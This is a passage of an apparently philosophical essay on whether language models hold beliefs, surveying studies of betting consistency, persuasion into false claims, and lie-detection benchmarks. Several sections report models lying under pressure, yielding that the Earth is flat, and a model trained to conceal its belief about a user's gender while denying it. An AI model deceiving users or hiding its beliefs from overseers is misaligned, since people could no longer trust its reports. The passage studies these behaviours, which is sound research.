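Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from some of the cases. For each new case, they either inferred z from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions, or inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers.

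### What the strong models could do and the weak ones couldn't

The nine models ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, and allowing a more complicated curve than the formula's, but neither change noticeably improved the predictions.

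In a harder version, they estimated the formula from two domains and two of the three ways of posing a choice, then used it to predict choices in the third domain, posed the third way. In effect, this meant predicting how a model would bet on survey experiments from how it screened patients and voted on werewolves. The predictions were still accurate for the strongest models but got worse for the weaker ones.

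An observer usually won't have 16 answers to go on. For the best models, the probability a model stated when asked had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, measured as improvement over guessing. Asking a strong model how likely something is therefore seems to be a good way to predict what it will do, at least in one-off decisions like these. Weak models' stated probabilities were a poorer guide.

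Weak models also had different tipping points for the same choice when it was worded differently, often needing a higher probability to accept it as a bet. Smolin and Wilder don't claim that this is irrational, since someone who dislikes risk might do the same. The effect had largely disappeared in the strongest model. They suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, but may not hold them as probabilities. Such a model would become more willing both to screen a patient and to bet that he is ill as its degree of belief rose, but it couldn't reliably convert that degree into a percentage.

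These results fit a credence, since every question concerned something uncertain and the experiment could not detect a belief that the model treated as settled. Smolin and Wilder claim only that "belief" is a useful word for predicting what capable models do. They say that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that the models really believe anything. A simple risk calculator that computed a probability for each patient and then applied the rule in the prompt would pass the medical part of their test perfectly.

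The prompts also told the models to reason before answering, so a strong model could estimate a probability afresh each time and then apply the rule. Its 16 answers would agree if it had a stored opinion about the patient, but also if it had none and reliably reached the same estimate. Similarly, Sydney might already believe that there are fewer than a thousand planets, or might work it out when somebody asks.

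### Saying one thing and betting another

Other researchers have found models acting against their own stated confidence. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers measured confidence in up to three ways: asking the model to state it, comparing the probabilities the model gave to the answers "true" and "false", and having the model answer 100 times and counting how often it gave the same answer.

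In the first experiment, the models bet on 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. If a model is 80 per cent confident that something will happen and the market puts the chance at 45 per cent, the model should bet that it will happen. No model bet on the side implied by its own confidence more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models bet on the other side more than half the time. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this, since GPT-4o placed perfect bets on a fair coin when the market's odds were wrong.

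At least some of these bets may have been sensible, because the models saw the market's figure when they placed a bet but not when they gave their confidence. The betting prompt warned that the market might be wrong, but that figure was still evidence. If a model's estimate fell from 80 to 40 per cent when it saw a market figure of 45, it would sensibly bet against its earlier opinion. The models also weren't betting at random. Pal and colleagues had them bet under two different rules for how much money was worth to them, and each model's choices of side under the two rules closely matched.

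The second experiment asked 400 trivia questions and let the models use a search tool if they were unsure. A consistent model should search more often when it is less confident. Most did, but the connection was moderate, and for some combinations of model and measure there was effectively none. In the third experiment, the researchers told a model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it backed down. A score of 1 meant the model always defended its more confident answers more often than its less confident ones, and −1 meant the reverse. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 0.44.

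In this last experiment, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 on a set of short factual questions when Pal and colleagues measured its confidence by repeated answers, but −0.89 when they used the probabilities of "true" and "false". The model had backed down on the same questions in both calculations, so the whole difference came from how they measured confidence. Pal and colleagues think their methods may have missed the confidence the models act on, or that a model may have no fixed confidence to find.

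Researchers can also look for confidence in a model's activations. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that probes recovered more accurate estimates of the hidden facts in a game than the models gave in words, but the models didn't reliably turn either kind of estimate into good moves. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models could decline to answer a question, and wrong answers carried a penalty. Their stated confidence was informative, but they kept answering even when the penalty was high. They would have lost less if they had used their stated confidence to decide when to decline. This gap between confidence and action could be the kind Smolin and Wilder found in weaker models, which had usable degrees of belief but the wrong tipping points.

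Actions can also reveal that a stated probability leaves something out. Suppose a model gives each of many patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease but recommends a test for only some of them, and those patients turn out to be ill more often. The model must be using information that isn't in its stated figure. Khurram Yamin, Wilder and colleagues looked for such leftover information in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). Adding a model's actions to its stated probability improved predictions by an average of about 15 per cent for Llama and 5 or 6 per cent for GPT, depending on the setting. The estimates are rough, and one of the two GPT figures was not clearly different from zero. Smolin and Wilder ran a related check using z instead of the stated probability and found little leftover information in the most capable models.

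### Learning from evidence

A believer should also change her mind by the right amount when she learns something. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for a model to take evidence into account and measured how far each departed from the rules of probability. Some came close to following those rules, while others seemed to rely on a rule of thumb the model had learned. Surprisingly, the latter often led to better results on the task itself.

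Suppose a model starts with a credence of 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) that a patient is ill. It treats two positive tests as independent, and each as four times as likely if he is ill. The rules of probability require it to multiply the odds by 4 twice, which gives 16 to 4, or a credence of 0.8. But if both tests really measure the same thing, the second adds nothing, and the correct figure is 0.5. A model that answered 0.55 would be inconsistent with its own assumptions but much closer to the correct figure. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong in places. Failing to follow the rules can therefore indicate incoherence without indicating bad judgment.

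*BayesBench* (Samanta et al., 2026) tested seven models, with between 3 and 70 billion weights, as evidence accumulated over several turns. The larger models were better at inferring the hidden facts behind the evidence, and occasionally matched the ideal answer, but they didn't reliably use what they had inferred to predict what would happen next.

These studies look less favourable to models than Smolin and Wilder's, partly because they tested different models. Gemma 3 4B and GPT-5.6 Terra took the same test, so the contrast between them must come from the models. Pal and colleagues tested seven models, none of which was among Smolin and Wilder's nine. The strongest of the seven are older than GPT-5.6, so some of the inconsistency Pal and colleagues found may have disappeared in newer models.

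The tests also differ in what they count as consistent. Smolin and Wilder's main analysis allows the confidence a model needs before it acts to vary between prompts. If a model always wants a 60 per cent chance of winning before it takes a bet at 2 to 1, its bets are predictable and it does well. Pal and colleagues would often count the same model as betting against its own confidence. They also compared one measurement of confidence with one action, so an error in either could look like a contradiction, whereas Smolin and Wilder combined several answers. One of Pal and colleagues' measures required a one-letter answer with no reasoning, and *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models without reasoning fail even at simple calculations of this sort. Researchers would have to give both tests to the same models to separate these influences.

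### Can a model be talked out of anything?

The patient's illness is a matter on which a model ought to be open to persuasion. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, chose claims on which it shouldn't be. They were interested in beliefs on which so much else depends that giving one up would mean revising a great deal of what one thinks. Their candidates were that the Earth is round, that 2 + 2 = 4, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. (They admit that the last is less central than the others.)

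They pressured the models without offering evidence against the claims. They argued that the model only repeats its training data and so knows nothing, asked it to trust them as a friend, turned its earlier concessions against it, and accused it of evasive habits of argument. They tested eight models in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026.

All 16 models gave way at least once. The earlier ones typically did so within three to eight turns, often after appeals to friendship. A DeepSeek model agreed to stop hiding behind its training data and wrote, "Just you and me. The Earth is flat." Some of the newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, resisted such appeals but yielded to philosophical arguments. They first conceded that their confidence was only a product of their training, and later accepted this as a reason to doubt the particular claim. Sokol and colleagues conclude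 that the models treated these claims as positions to argue for, and held them only as long as they had a reply.

Their criterion was strict. They ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it agreed or suspended judgment even once. A model that defended the round Earth in four conversations and declined to take sides in the fifth would have failed, and Sokol and colleagues don't report how often each outcome occurred. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a conversation stopped when the model gave way or continued to the twentieth turn. This matters because a model that gave way and then went straight back to saying the Earth is round was probably humouring the user.

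It is also hard to tell whether a model that wrote "the Earth is flat" had changed its mind. After GPT-4o gave in, it described horizons as edges and the sun as a lamp moving overhead. A new belief should affect inference in this way, but a novelist could write the same passage without believing it. One possible test is to ask the model, in the same conversation, to plan the shortest flight from Chile to Australia. If it used a globe to work out the route, it would still be relying on a round Earth while saying that the Earth is flat.

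None of this shows that models are less coherent than people. Sokol and colleagues point out that they didn't test people in the same conversations. Pal and colleagues also tested only models, as did Smolin and Wilder.

### Who would the believer be?

Pal and colleagues' trivia experiment measured a model's confidence in one conversation and its decision whether to search in another. If the believer is the weights behind both conversations, a mismatch between the confidence and the decision looks like inconsistency. But if each conversation has its own believer, the mismatch is no stranger than Sydney being sure there is beer in the fridge while her flatmate goes to check.

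*From Prompts to Posteriors* provides some evidence for the second view. It tested whether models obey basic rules of probability, such as that two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. Models often broke the rules when each probability came from a different conversation, but the stronger ones mostly obeyed them within a single dialogue. However, a model's input in a dialogue includes its earlier answers, so if it has already written that the chance of rain is 70 per cent, it can get the chance of no rain by subtraction.

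Smolin and Wilder approached the question by splitting conversations into branches. They took 30 cases from each domain and had each of two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about every case five separate times without asking for a probability. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times, this time asking for a probability, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

If the weights alone fixed the model's opinion of a case, it shouldn't matter which piece of reasoning an answer followed. In fact, the reasoning typically explained about half of the variation among answers to the same case. For example, the answers about one patient might average 20 per cent after one piece of reasoning and 40 per cent after another. Each average is then 10 points from the overall average of 30. If individual answers also typically fall about 10 points from the average for their own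 piece of reasoning, the choice of reasoning accounts for half the variance:

10² / (10² + 10²) = 0.5

In a second experiment, they collected all 16 answers after each piece of reasoning. They could usually predict a model's decisions to some extent from probabilities it gave after different reasoning about the same case, so instances that share weights tend to have similar opinions. Their predictions were better, sometimes much better, when they used probabilities that followed the same reasoning. An instance seems to start with opinions that its weights make likely and develop them as it reasons, so both the weights and the instance help predict what it will do.

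Chalmers answers that the believer is tied to the thread of a conversation. He speaks of "quasi-beliefs" to leave open whether they are real beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, also think that a "virtual instance" is one of the best candidates for a mind, if language models have minds. It is virtual because different machines can take turns running the same conversation. They argue that the attention mechanism, which lets the network use what it computed for earlier words when it processes a new one, provides connections over time somewhat like those within a person's mind.

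These connections may hold little that the model hasn't written down. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, a model had to choose something secretly and answer yes-or-no questions while a user tried to guess it. The models struggled to stick to one choice from turn to turn. Perhaps they had never chosen anything and were only giving answers that fitted the earlier ones. Either way, a thread that can't keep a secret choice for the length of a game isn't a very good example of something with standing states.

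Beckmann and Butlin's other two candidates are personas, the characters that a model takes on. One is a persona that belongs to a single conversation, and the other is a persona that belongs to the model and appears in many conversations, as the helpful assistant does. They take this idea seriously partly because researchers have found "persona vectors", patterns in a model's activations that go with particular character traits. Training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave badly in others, as if it had adopted a different character. Wilder wonders whether a model is a platform that simulates many agents with different beliefs, or a single underlying agent with beliefs of its own.

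How we describe the DeepSeek model that came to say the Earth is flat depends on whether the believer is the thread or the persona. If the thread is the believer, it gave up a belief it had defended a few turns earlier. If the persona is, a devoted-friend persona may have replaced a sensible-assistant persona without either changing its mind. But we could explain away any contradiction by positing a new persona, so the second account needs independent evidence, such as a change in the persona vectors when the model gave in.

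The answer may depend on which belief is being attributed to a model. Almost any instance of a capable model will say that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya, so it is natural to attribute that belief to the weights, or to a persona that many conversations share. But an opinion about whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf is a werewolf exists only in conversations that contain the game's transcript, and it depends partly on how the model's reasoning happened to go.

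## Should machines be held to a standard that people may not meet?

Sydney might not do well on the tests that researchers give to language models. She told a guest that the beer was in the garage and then looked for it in the fridge. There may be no answer to whether she still believes her first landlord was called Kowalski. Nobody concludes that she has no beliefs, so it seems unfair to draw that conclusion about a model because its answers don't match its bets.

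We can turn this complaint into an argument from parity:

1. People have beliefs.
2. People have no internal states that are all-or-nothing, stored as propositions, and responsible for speech, inference and action alike.
3. So a system can have beliefs without having such states.
4. So a language model's lack of such states doesn't show that it has no beliefs.

Eliminativists deny that people have beliefs, but they would hardly conclude that chatbots do. The claim that human beliefs lack the internal states the standard picture requires goes beyond the evidence, since Sydney may well have a stored representation of the beer that meets every requirement. But the argument needs only one belief without such a state. Sydney's belief that people are unreliable may be an example, because it seems to consist only in how she treats them.

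A critic could reply that human beliefs usually depart from the standard picture in one respect at a time, while a model's may depart from it in several at once. Sydney's memory of her landlord's name has faded, so it isn't all-or-nothing, but what she half remembers is still definite, and it affects her speech and her actions alike. To answer this, a defender of the model would need an example of a human belief that departs from the picture in about as many respects as the model's does.

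Even if the argument works, it removes only one objection. Penguins show that a bird doesn't have to fly, but that gives us no reason to think a stone is a bird. Similarly, the argument gives us no positive reason to think that models have beliefs. It also doesn't answer objections based on standards that people do meet. For example, Shanahan objected that the simple chatbots of 2022 couldn't check their words against the world, but Sydney can do that by opening the fridge.

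### Different ways of falling short

The best reply to the parity argument is that people and language models may both fall short of the standard, but people's beliefs may still work well enough to be useful. Similarly, a watch that loses a minute a day is more useful for catching a train than one that has stopped, though neither is a perfect clock. However untidy Sydney's beliefs are, they connect what she sees, remembers, needs and does. She sees the beer on Monday, remembers it on Tuesday, gets thirsty and walks to the fridge.

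These connections also help us find out what someone believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that we can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. We know roughly what a dog wants, so when it sneaks into the kitchen as soon as its owner leaves, we can guess that it believes there is food there. With a language model, we are often unsure about both its beliefs and its desires. The paper adds that a model's beliefs depend on context far more than a person's or an animal's do. And if a model only produces text, it takes no other actions that we could check its statements against.

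Current agents have some of these connections. Their tools let them act and check facts, and many can look at pictures and video, so they have something like perception. This is narrower than Sydney's perception, since an agent usually gets only what its user or tools supply.

Memory is a bigger difference. Sydney can learn in a second that her flatmate is allergic to nuts and remember it for the rest of her life. An agent that learns this from a user typically keeps it only for that conversation, or for later conversations with that user if the product stores notes. What the model learned in training lasts much longer, but ordinary conversations don't add to it.

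It is also hard to find anything like a need in a model. Smith and colleagues compare the claim that a model wants to reduce its errors in training to the claim that every animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness. The second claim may describe what selection favoured, but not anything the animal thinks about. An agent does pursue goals, such as finishing the task its user gave it, but nothing obviously happens to it if it fails, whereas Sydney gets thirstier.

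None of these connections is clearly essential to belief. People with severe amnesia have beliefs, and a monk who had overcome every bodily craving would still believe that he was in a monastery. But the connections help us tell belief from pretence. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in a system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation) that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They found it very hard to get Gemini to drop this claim, though it did when they gave it convincing evidence. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it dropped the claim more easily. They suggest that the first instruction changed what the model believed about itself.

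This apparent instability may be less strange than it seems. Sydney would have trouble believing that she was someone else because she has a body, a passport and thirty years of memories. A model has much less evidence about what it is, and the system prompt may be the best it has. So the instability could come from a lack of lasting memory and perception, rather than from an inability to hold beliefs.

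Action can sometimes settle what a model believes when its words don't. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained a model to treat its user as a woman but to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending, instead of "allé". When another asked directly, it said it had no information about the user's gender. The translation is better evidence than the denial, for the same reason that the dog's trip to the kitchen is good evidence. (The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, could also read the model's reasoning, in which it stated that the user was female and that it should deny knowing this.)

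### Belief in several dimensions

If no single feature is necessary for belief, we might ask how much a model's states resemble typical beliefs, and in which ways, instead of asking whether the model has beliefs. Shevlin (2026) proposes something like this in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*.

Shevlin begins by calling some psychological concepts "deep", meaning that they refer partly to how the mind does a job. Mental imagery is one. Some people report having none, yet they can still do tasks that most people solve by picturing things, such as working out whether two shapes match when one is rotated. We say that they manage without imagery, rather than that they have an unusual kind. Shevlin thinks belief is a relatively "shallow" concept, meaning that we apply it mostly on the basis of stable patterns in behaviour and care less about the mechanism.

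Representationalists such as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum will disagree, since they count discomfort at contrary evidence as part of belief. Shevlin accepts that language models are unlikely to meet such conditions, but he thinks the right account of belief depends on what we want to explain. The cells that detect light in human eyes work differently from those in insect eyes. A theory of vision in vertebrates should mention the human kind, but a theory of vision in all animals has to be more general. Similarly, a theory of human belief might include the discomfort, while a theory of belief in intelligent systems might leave it out.

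This could make belief too easy to have, since we can also predict a chess computer by saying that it thinks its queen is in danger. Shevlin replies that such a "belief" is good only for chess, whereas a language model has belief-like states about almost everything people write about, and can combine them. He also borrows an idea from the philosopher Andy Egan, who suggested that delusions may lie halfway between belief and imagination, and that an attitude can be more or less belief-like in many respects. Shevlin mentions three: how well the attitude responds to evidence, how widely the mind uses it in reasoning, and how much feeling it carries. He doesn't give scores, but a rough comparison might look like this:

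| | Responds to evidence | Used in reasoning | Carries feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney: there is beer in the fridge | Readily | Widely | A little |
| Capgras patient: an impostor has replaced my wife | Hardly at all | In some ways but not others | Often a lot |
| Chatbot: Nairobi is the capital of Kenya | Often, but sometimes to mere insistence too | Widely | None that anyone has demonstrated |
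| Chess computer: my queen is in danger | Readily, if the evidence is on the board | Only about chess | None that anyone has demonstrated |

These degrees are closer to what Schwitzgebel means by in-between believing, but they separate the different respects in which an attitude can resemble a typical belief. They aren't credences, because someone can be completely certain of something and still have an attitude that isn't much like a typical belief, as the Capgras patient may.

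The comparison is more informative than a yes or no, but it doesn't settle who believes more. Suppose we score each attitude from 0 to 10 in the three respects, and give the patient 1, 4 and 9 and the chatbot 7, 8 and 0. The chatbot's total is 15 and the patient's is 14. If we count feeling, the third score, twice, the patient's total rises to 23 and the chatbot's stays at 15. The scores don't determine how much feeling should count, and philosophers who disagree about whether models have beliefs will probably disagree about that too. So Shevlin's proposal helps us say exactly how a model differs from a person, but part of the old dispute remains as a disagreement about how to weight the three respects.

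### Belief without the commitment

Chalmers avoids the dispute by defining a new term, "quasi-belief". A system quasi-believes that P if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes P. An interpretationist would say that this is what belief is. Chalmers doesn't claim that, so someone who rejects interpretationism can still agree that a chatbot quasi-believes that Nairobi is the capital of Kenya.

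The term is useful when belief itself isn't the topic. Suppose a coding agent keeps writing Linux-only commands for a user on Windows. Saying that the agent thinks it is on Linux helps us identify what to correct and which other commands are likely to fail. If someone objects that software can't think anything, we can say "quasi-thinks" and go back to fixing the program.

Quasi-beliefs are also easy to have, as Chalmers accepts. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat quasi-believes that there is a wall by the sofa. So if we find that a language model has quasi-beliefs, we learn little about how much it has in common with Sydney.

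One objection to the term "quasi-belief" is that it makes language models seem more like people than they are. It suggests something that works nearly like a belief, so we may expect it to have a belief's usual effects and be surprised when it has only some. Similarly, rationalising, or inventing good reasons for something one wanted to do anyway, can look a lot like reasoning, but it would be a mistake to call it "quasi-reasoning" and expect it to lead to the truth most of the time. On this view, we should track what a model does in each kind of situation and not assume that what we learn in one will hold in another. The objection has some merit, because a single instruction to play a villain can reverse much of what a model seems to believe.

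Chalmers answers that a core of consistency is enough. A model may be too erratic for us to say what it quasi-believes about some subjects, but we can still say what it quasi-believes about capital cities. This is an empirical claim, and Smolin and Wilder's results support it for capable models making judgments under uncertainty. It is less certain for a model under pressure from a determined user.

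Another objection is that the word "quasi-belief" exaggerates the difference between people and models. Human beliefs are also patchy and depend on context, so they may have more in common with a model's quasi-beliefs than with the tidy states in philosophy books. If we say that Sydney believes things and the chatbot only quasi-believes them, we assume a difference we haven't shown.

This is a fair complaint about how people might use the word, but not about the definition. Sydney's behaviour can be interpreted as a believer's, so she has quasi-beliefs too. The definition leaves open whether she also has something more, and whether the chatbot does. The danger is that people will gradually move from saying "this model has quasi-beliefs, and I take no view on whether they are beliefs" to saying "this model has only quasi-beliefs", which needs its own argument.

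### Doing without the word

A more radical proposal is to describe each ability separately. We could report that a model names Nairobi as the capital of Kenya in 98 of 100 wordings of the question, books flights to the right city, and gives in to one in ten users who insist on Mombasa, rather than saying that it believes Nairobi is the capital. (The numbers are invented.) Sceptics and enthusiasts about machine belief could both accept the whole report.

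Chalmers notes that researchers already often say that AI systems have "models", "goals" and "probabilities" rather than "beliefs", "desires" and "credences", which sound more like claims about a mind. Smith and colleagues consider going further and measuring only behaviour, such as whether a model acts differently when it is more obvious that someone is testing it.

A list has the disadvantage of covering only what somebody has checked. If we say that Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge, we can predict what she will do in situations nobody has listed, such as when a friend rings to ask whether to bring drinks. The word "believes" is a short description of a great many facts, so Dennett's point about patterns applies. If a model's behaviour has such a pattern, we lose predictions of this kind by refusing to call it a belief. If it doesn't, the list is safer, because talking of belief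 could lead us to make predictions that fail.

So the choice depends partly on what we want to do. Someone fixing a coding agent needs a quick prediction and can talk of quasi-beliefs. Someone deciding whether a hospital should use a model would do better with the list. But we seem to need the word "belief" for some questions, such as whether a model is lying.

### Can a model lie if it has no stable belief?

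If Sydney forgets that she has beer and tells a guest there is none, she is mistaken but not lying. Lying is usually defined as saying something one believes to be false, intending the listener to accept it as true. Testing for lying therefore requires knowing what the speaker believes.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built such a test from 1,500 examples. Each one concerns a claim that researchers can check, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. The model first gets a "pressure prompt", which gives it a reason to say something false without telling it to lie. In a separate conversation, the researchers ask it about the same claim three times, neutrally. If the claim is simply true or false, they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and the model has lied if its answer under pressure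 contradicts them. (The intention to mislead is part of the scenario, and the researchers don't test for it separately.)

If the neutral answers disagree with one another, Ren and colleagues record the model as having no belief about the claim, so nothing it says can count as a lie. This follows from the definition, but it makes the scores odd. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model that was right about the facts only 23 per cent of the time, has the lowest rate of lying of all the models. The last column of the table excludes cases in which the model was evasive or had no belief, and gives the percentage of the rest in which it lied.

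| Model | Lied (%) | Honest (%) | Evasive or no belief (%) | Lies among clear cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 | 14 | 73 | 49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27 | 48 | 26 | 36 |
| Grok 2 | 63 | 14 | 23 | 82 |

By the usual score, Llama lied half as often as Claude. Among the clear cases, it lied more often than Claude did. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power tended to lie more, and they worried that this might be only because small models have fewer beliefs to contradict. When they removed the cases without a belief, the trend became weaker but didn't disappear. (All the models date from early 2025 or before.)

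A belief can also be stable in neutral conversations but change under the pressure prompt. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving out prompts that offered new evidence, but Gemini's conversion to Qwen suggests that a prompt can change what a model seems to believe without offering any. If each conversation has its own believer, the test may also compare what one believer says with what another thinks.

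Role-play causes a related problem. In one MASK example, the model plays a secret service agent at an underground facility after a security breach, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes, but also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. MASK would count this as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini believed it was in that situation, in which case it was no more lying than an actor is. But when Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its last answer had been true, its reply matched their verdict in 84 per cent of the clear cases. This suggests the test usually identifies statements the model would call untrue outside the role, even if "lie" isn't always the right word for them.

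When a model plays a character, we could instead decide whether the character's beliefs or the model's count. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave models roles such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a conspiracy theorist. A model playing the conspiracy theorist said the government had filmed the Moon landing on a Hollywood set. The claim is sincere by the character's beliefs, but von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie because it contradicts what the same model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. They use this standard because a user who reads the claim gets the same false information whatever is going on inside the model.

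This gives researchers a clear rule, but "lie" no longer means quite what it does for people. Lies of this kind also turned out to be hard to detect. Many of the eight existing probes that the researchers tested did badly at telling the assistant's true answers from the character's false ones with the same role in force. Some responded to whether an answer followed instructions, or to how likely the model was to give it, rather than to whether it was true. A new probe, with training data designed to separate truth from following instructions, did better.

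The problem is worse when developers train a model to say something false. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might be lying, might have come to believe the claim, or might just have acquired a reflex. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. So they built 13 models of their own, including the one that wrote "allée", and checked that the hidden belief appeared in each model's reasoning.

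The researchers tried three lie detectors that used a model's activations or the probabilities of its answers. On models that were only prompted to lie, the detectors typically scored between 0.81 and 0.85, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the 13 trained models, they scored between 0.50 and 0.65. A detector that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed that they were lying. They admit that the problem is circular, since testing a lie detector requires a model that is definitely lying, and knowing that it is lying already requires a way to detect what it believes.

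Quasi-belief doesn't break this circle, because we still have to decide which conversation shows what the model quasi-believes. Graded belief makes some cases easier to describe. If a model says "Nairobi" in 60 per cent of neutral conversations and "Mombasa" when its user wants to hear that, calling this somewhat like a lie seems better than insisting on a yes or no. A behavioural description would include only the two sets of answers. That is enough to warn a user not to rely on the model, but not enough to determine whether the model is trying to deceive anyone, which is what people who worry about dangerous AI most want to know.

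### Does it matter what we do to a believer?

Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake. If Sydney kicks her flatmate's dog, she wrongs the dog, but if she kicks his bicycle, she wrongs only the flatmate. Whether a language model's beliefs affect its moral status depends on what moral status requires.

On one common view, moral status requires consciousness, and perhaps the ability to feel pleasure or pain. A model with tidy beliefs about every city in the world could then lack moral status, even though a creature that can suffer could matter a great deal with hardly any beliefs. The evidence about belief would then be nearly irrelevant to moral status, except to those who think that only conscious things can have beliefs.

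On another view, wanting things is enough to have interests. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in "AI Wellbeing" that several leading theories of the mind, combined with leading theories of what makes a life go well, imply that some existing AI agents have wellbeing, and that consciousness may not be necessary for it. "Taking AI Welfare Seriously", a 2024 report by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and others, treats consciousness and what it calls robust agency as two separate reasons AI systems might matter morally. The simplest kind of agency it considers is the ability to pursue goals through beliefs, desires and intentions.

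Belief isn't enough even on this second view. An encyclopedia that somehow believed everything printed in it, but wanted nothing, would have no wishes for us to frustrate. Desires matter more than beliefs, which matter mainly because nothing can pursue what it wants without some idea of how things are. That makes the case for current models harder to assess, because their desires are at least as uncertain as their beliefs.

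Moral status could be all-or-nothing even if belief and desire come in degrees. People mature gradually, for example, but gain the full right to vote on one birthday. Someone could hold that all systems above a certain level of agency matter morally, and equally so, while those below it don't matter at all. The cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, as a voting age is, and a mistake about it could be much more serious.

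Someone else could hold that moral status rises with the degree of agency, but that requires a single scale. Shevlin's profiles don't provide one until we decide how much weight to give each dimension. Those weights would also need a moral justification, unlike weights used only to predict what a model will do. For example, whether a chatbot has feelings may make little difference to whether it books the right flight, but a great deal of difference to whether it matters morally how we treat it.

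We should also distinguish a low degree of moral status from a low probability of having it. If there is a 10 per cent chance that an agent matters as much as a dog, deleting it is either quite serious or not serious at all, and we don't know which. If we are certain that it matters a tenth as much as a dog, deleting it is a small wrong. Both cases could justify the same precautions, but more research could remove the uncertainty in the first case and would not make the wrong in the second any smaller.

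Talking of quasi-desires doesn't help here. A robot vacuum cleaner quasi-desires to cover the whole floor, but hardly anyone thinks Sydney wrongs it by switching it off before it finishes. Anyone who thinks desires are enough for moral status must either say what a real desire has that the vacuum cleaner's quasi-desire lacks, or accept that the vacuum cleaner matters a little morally.
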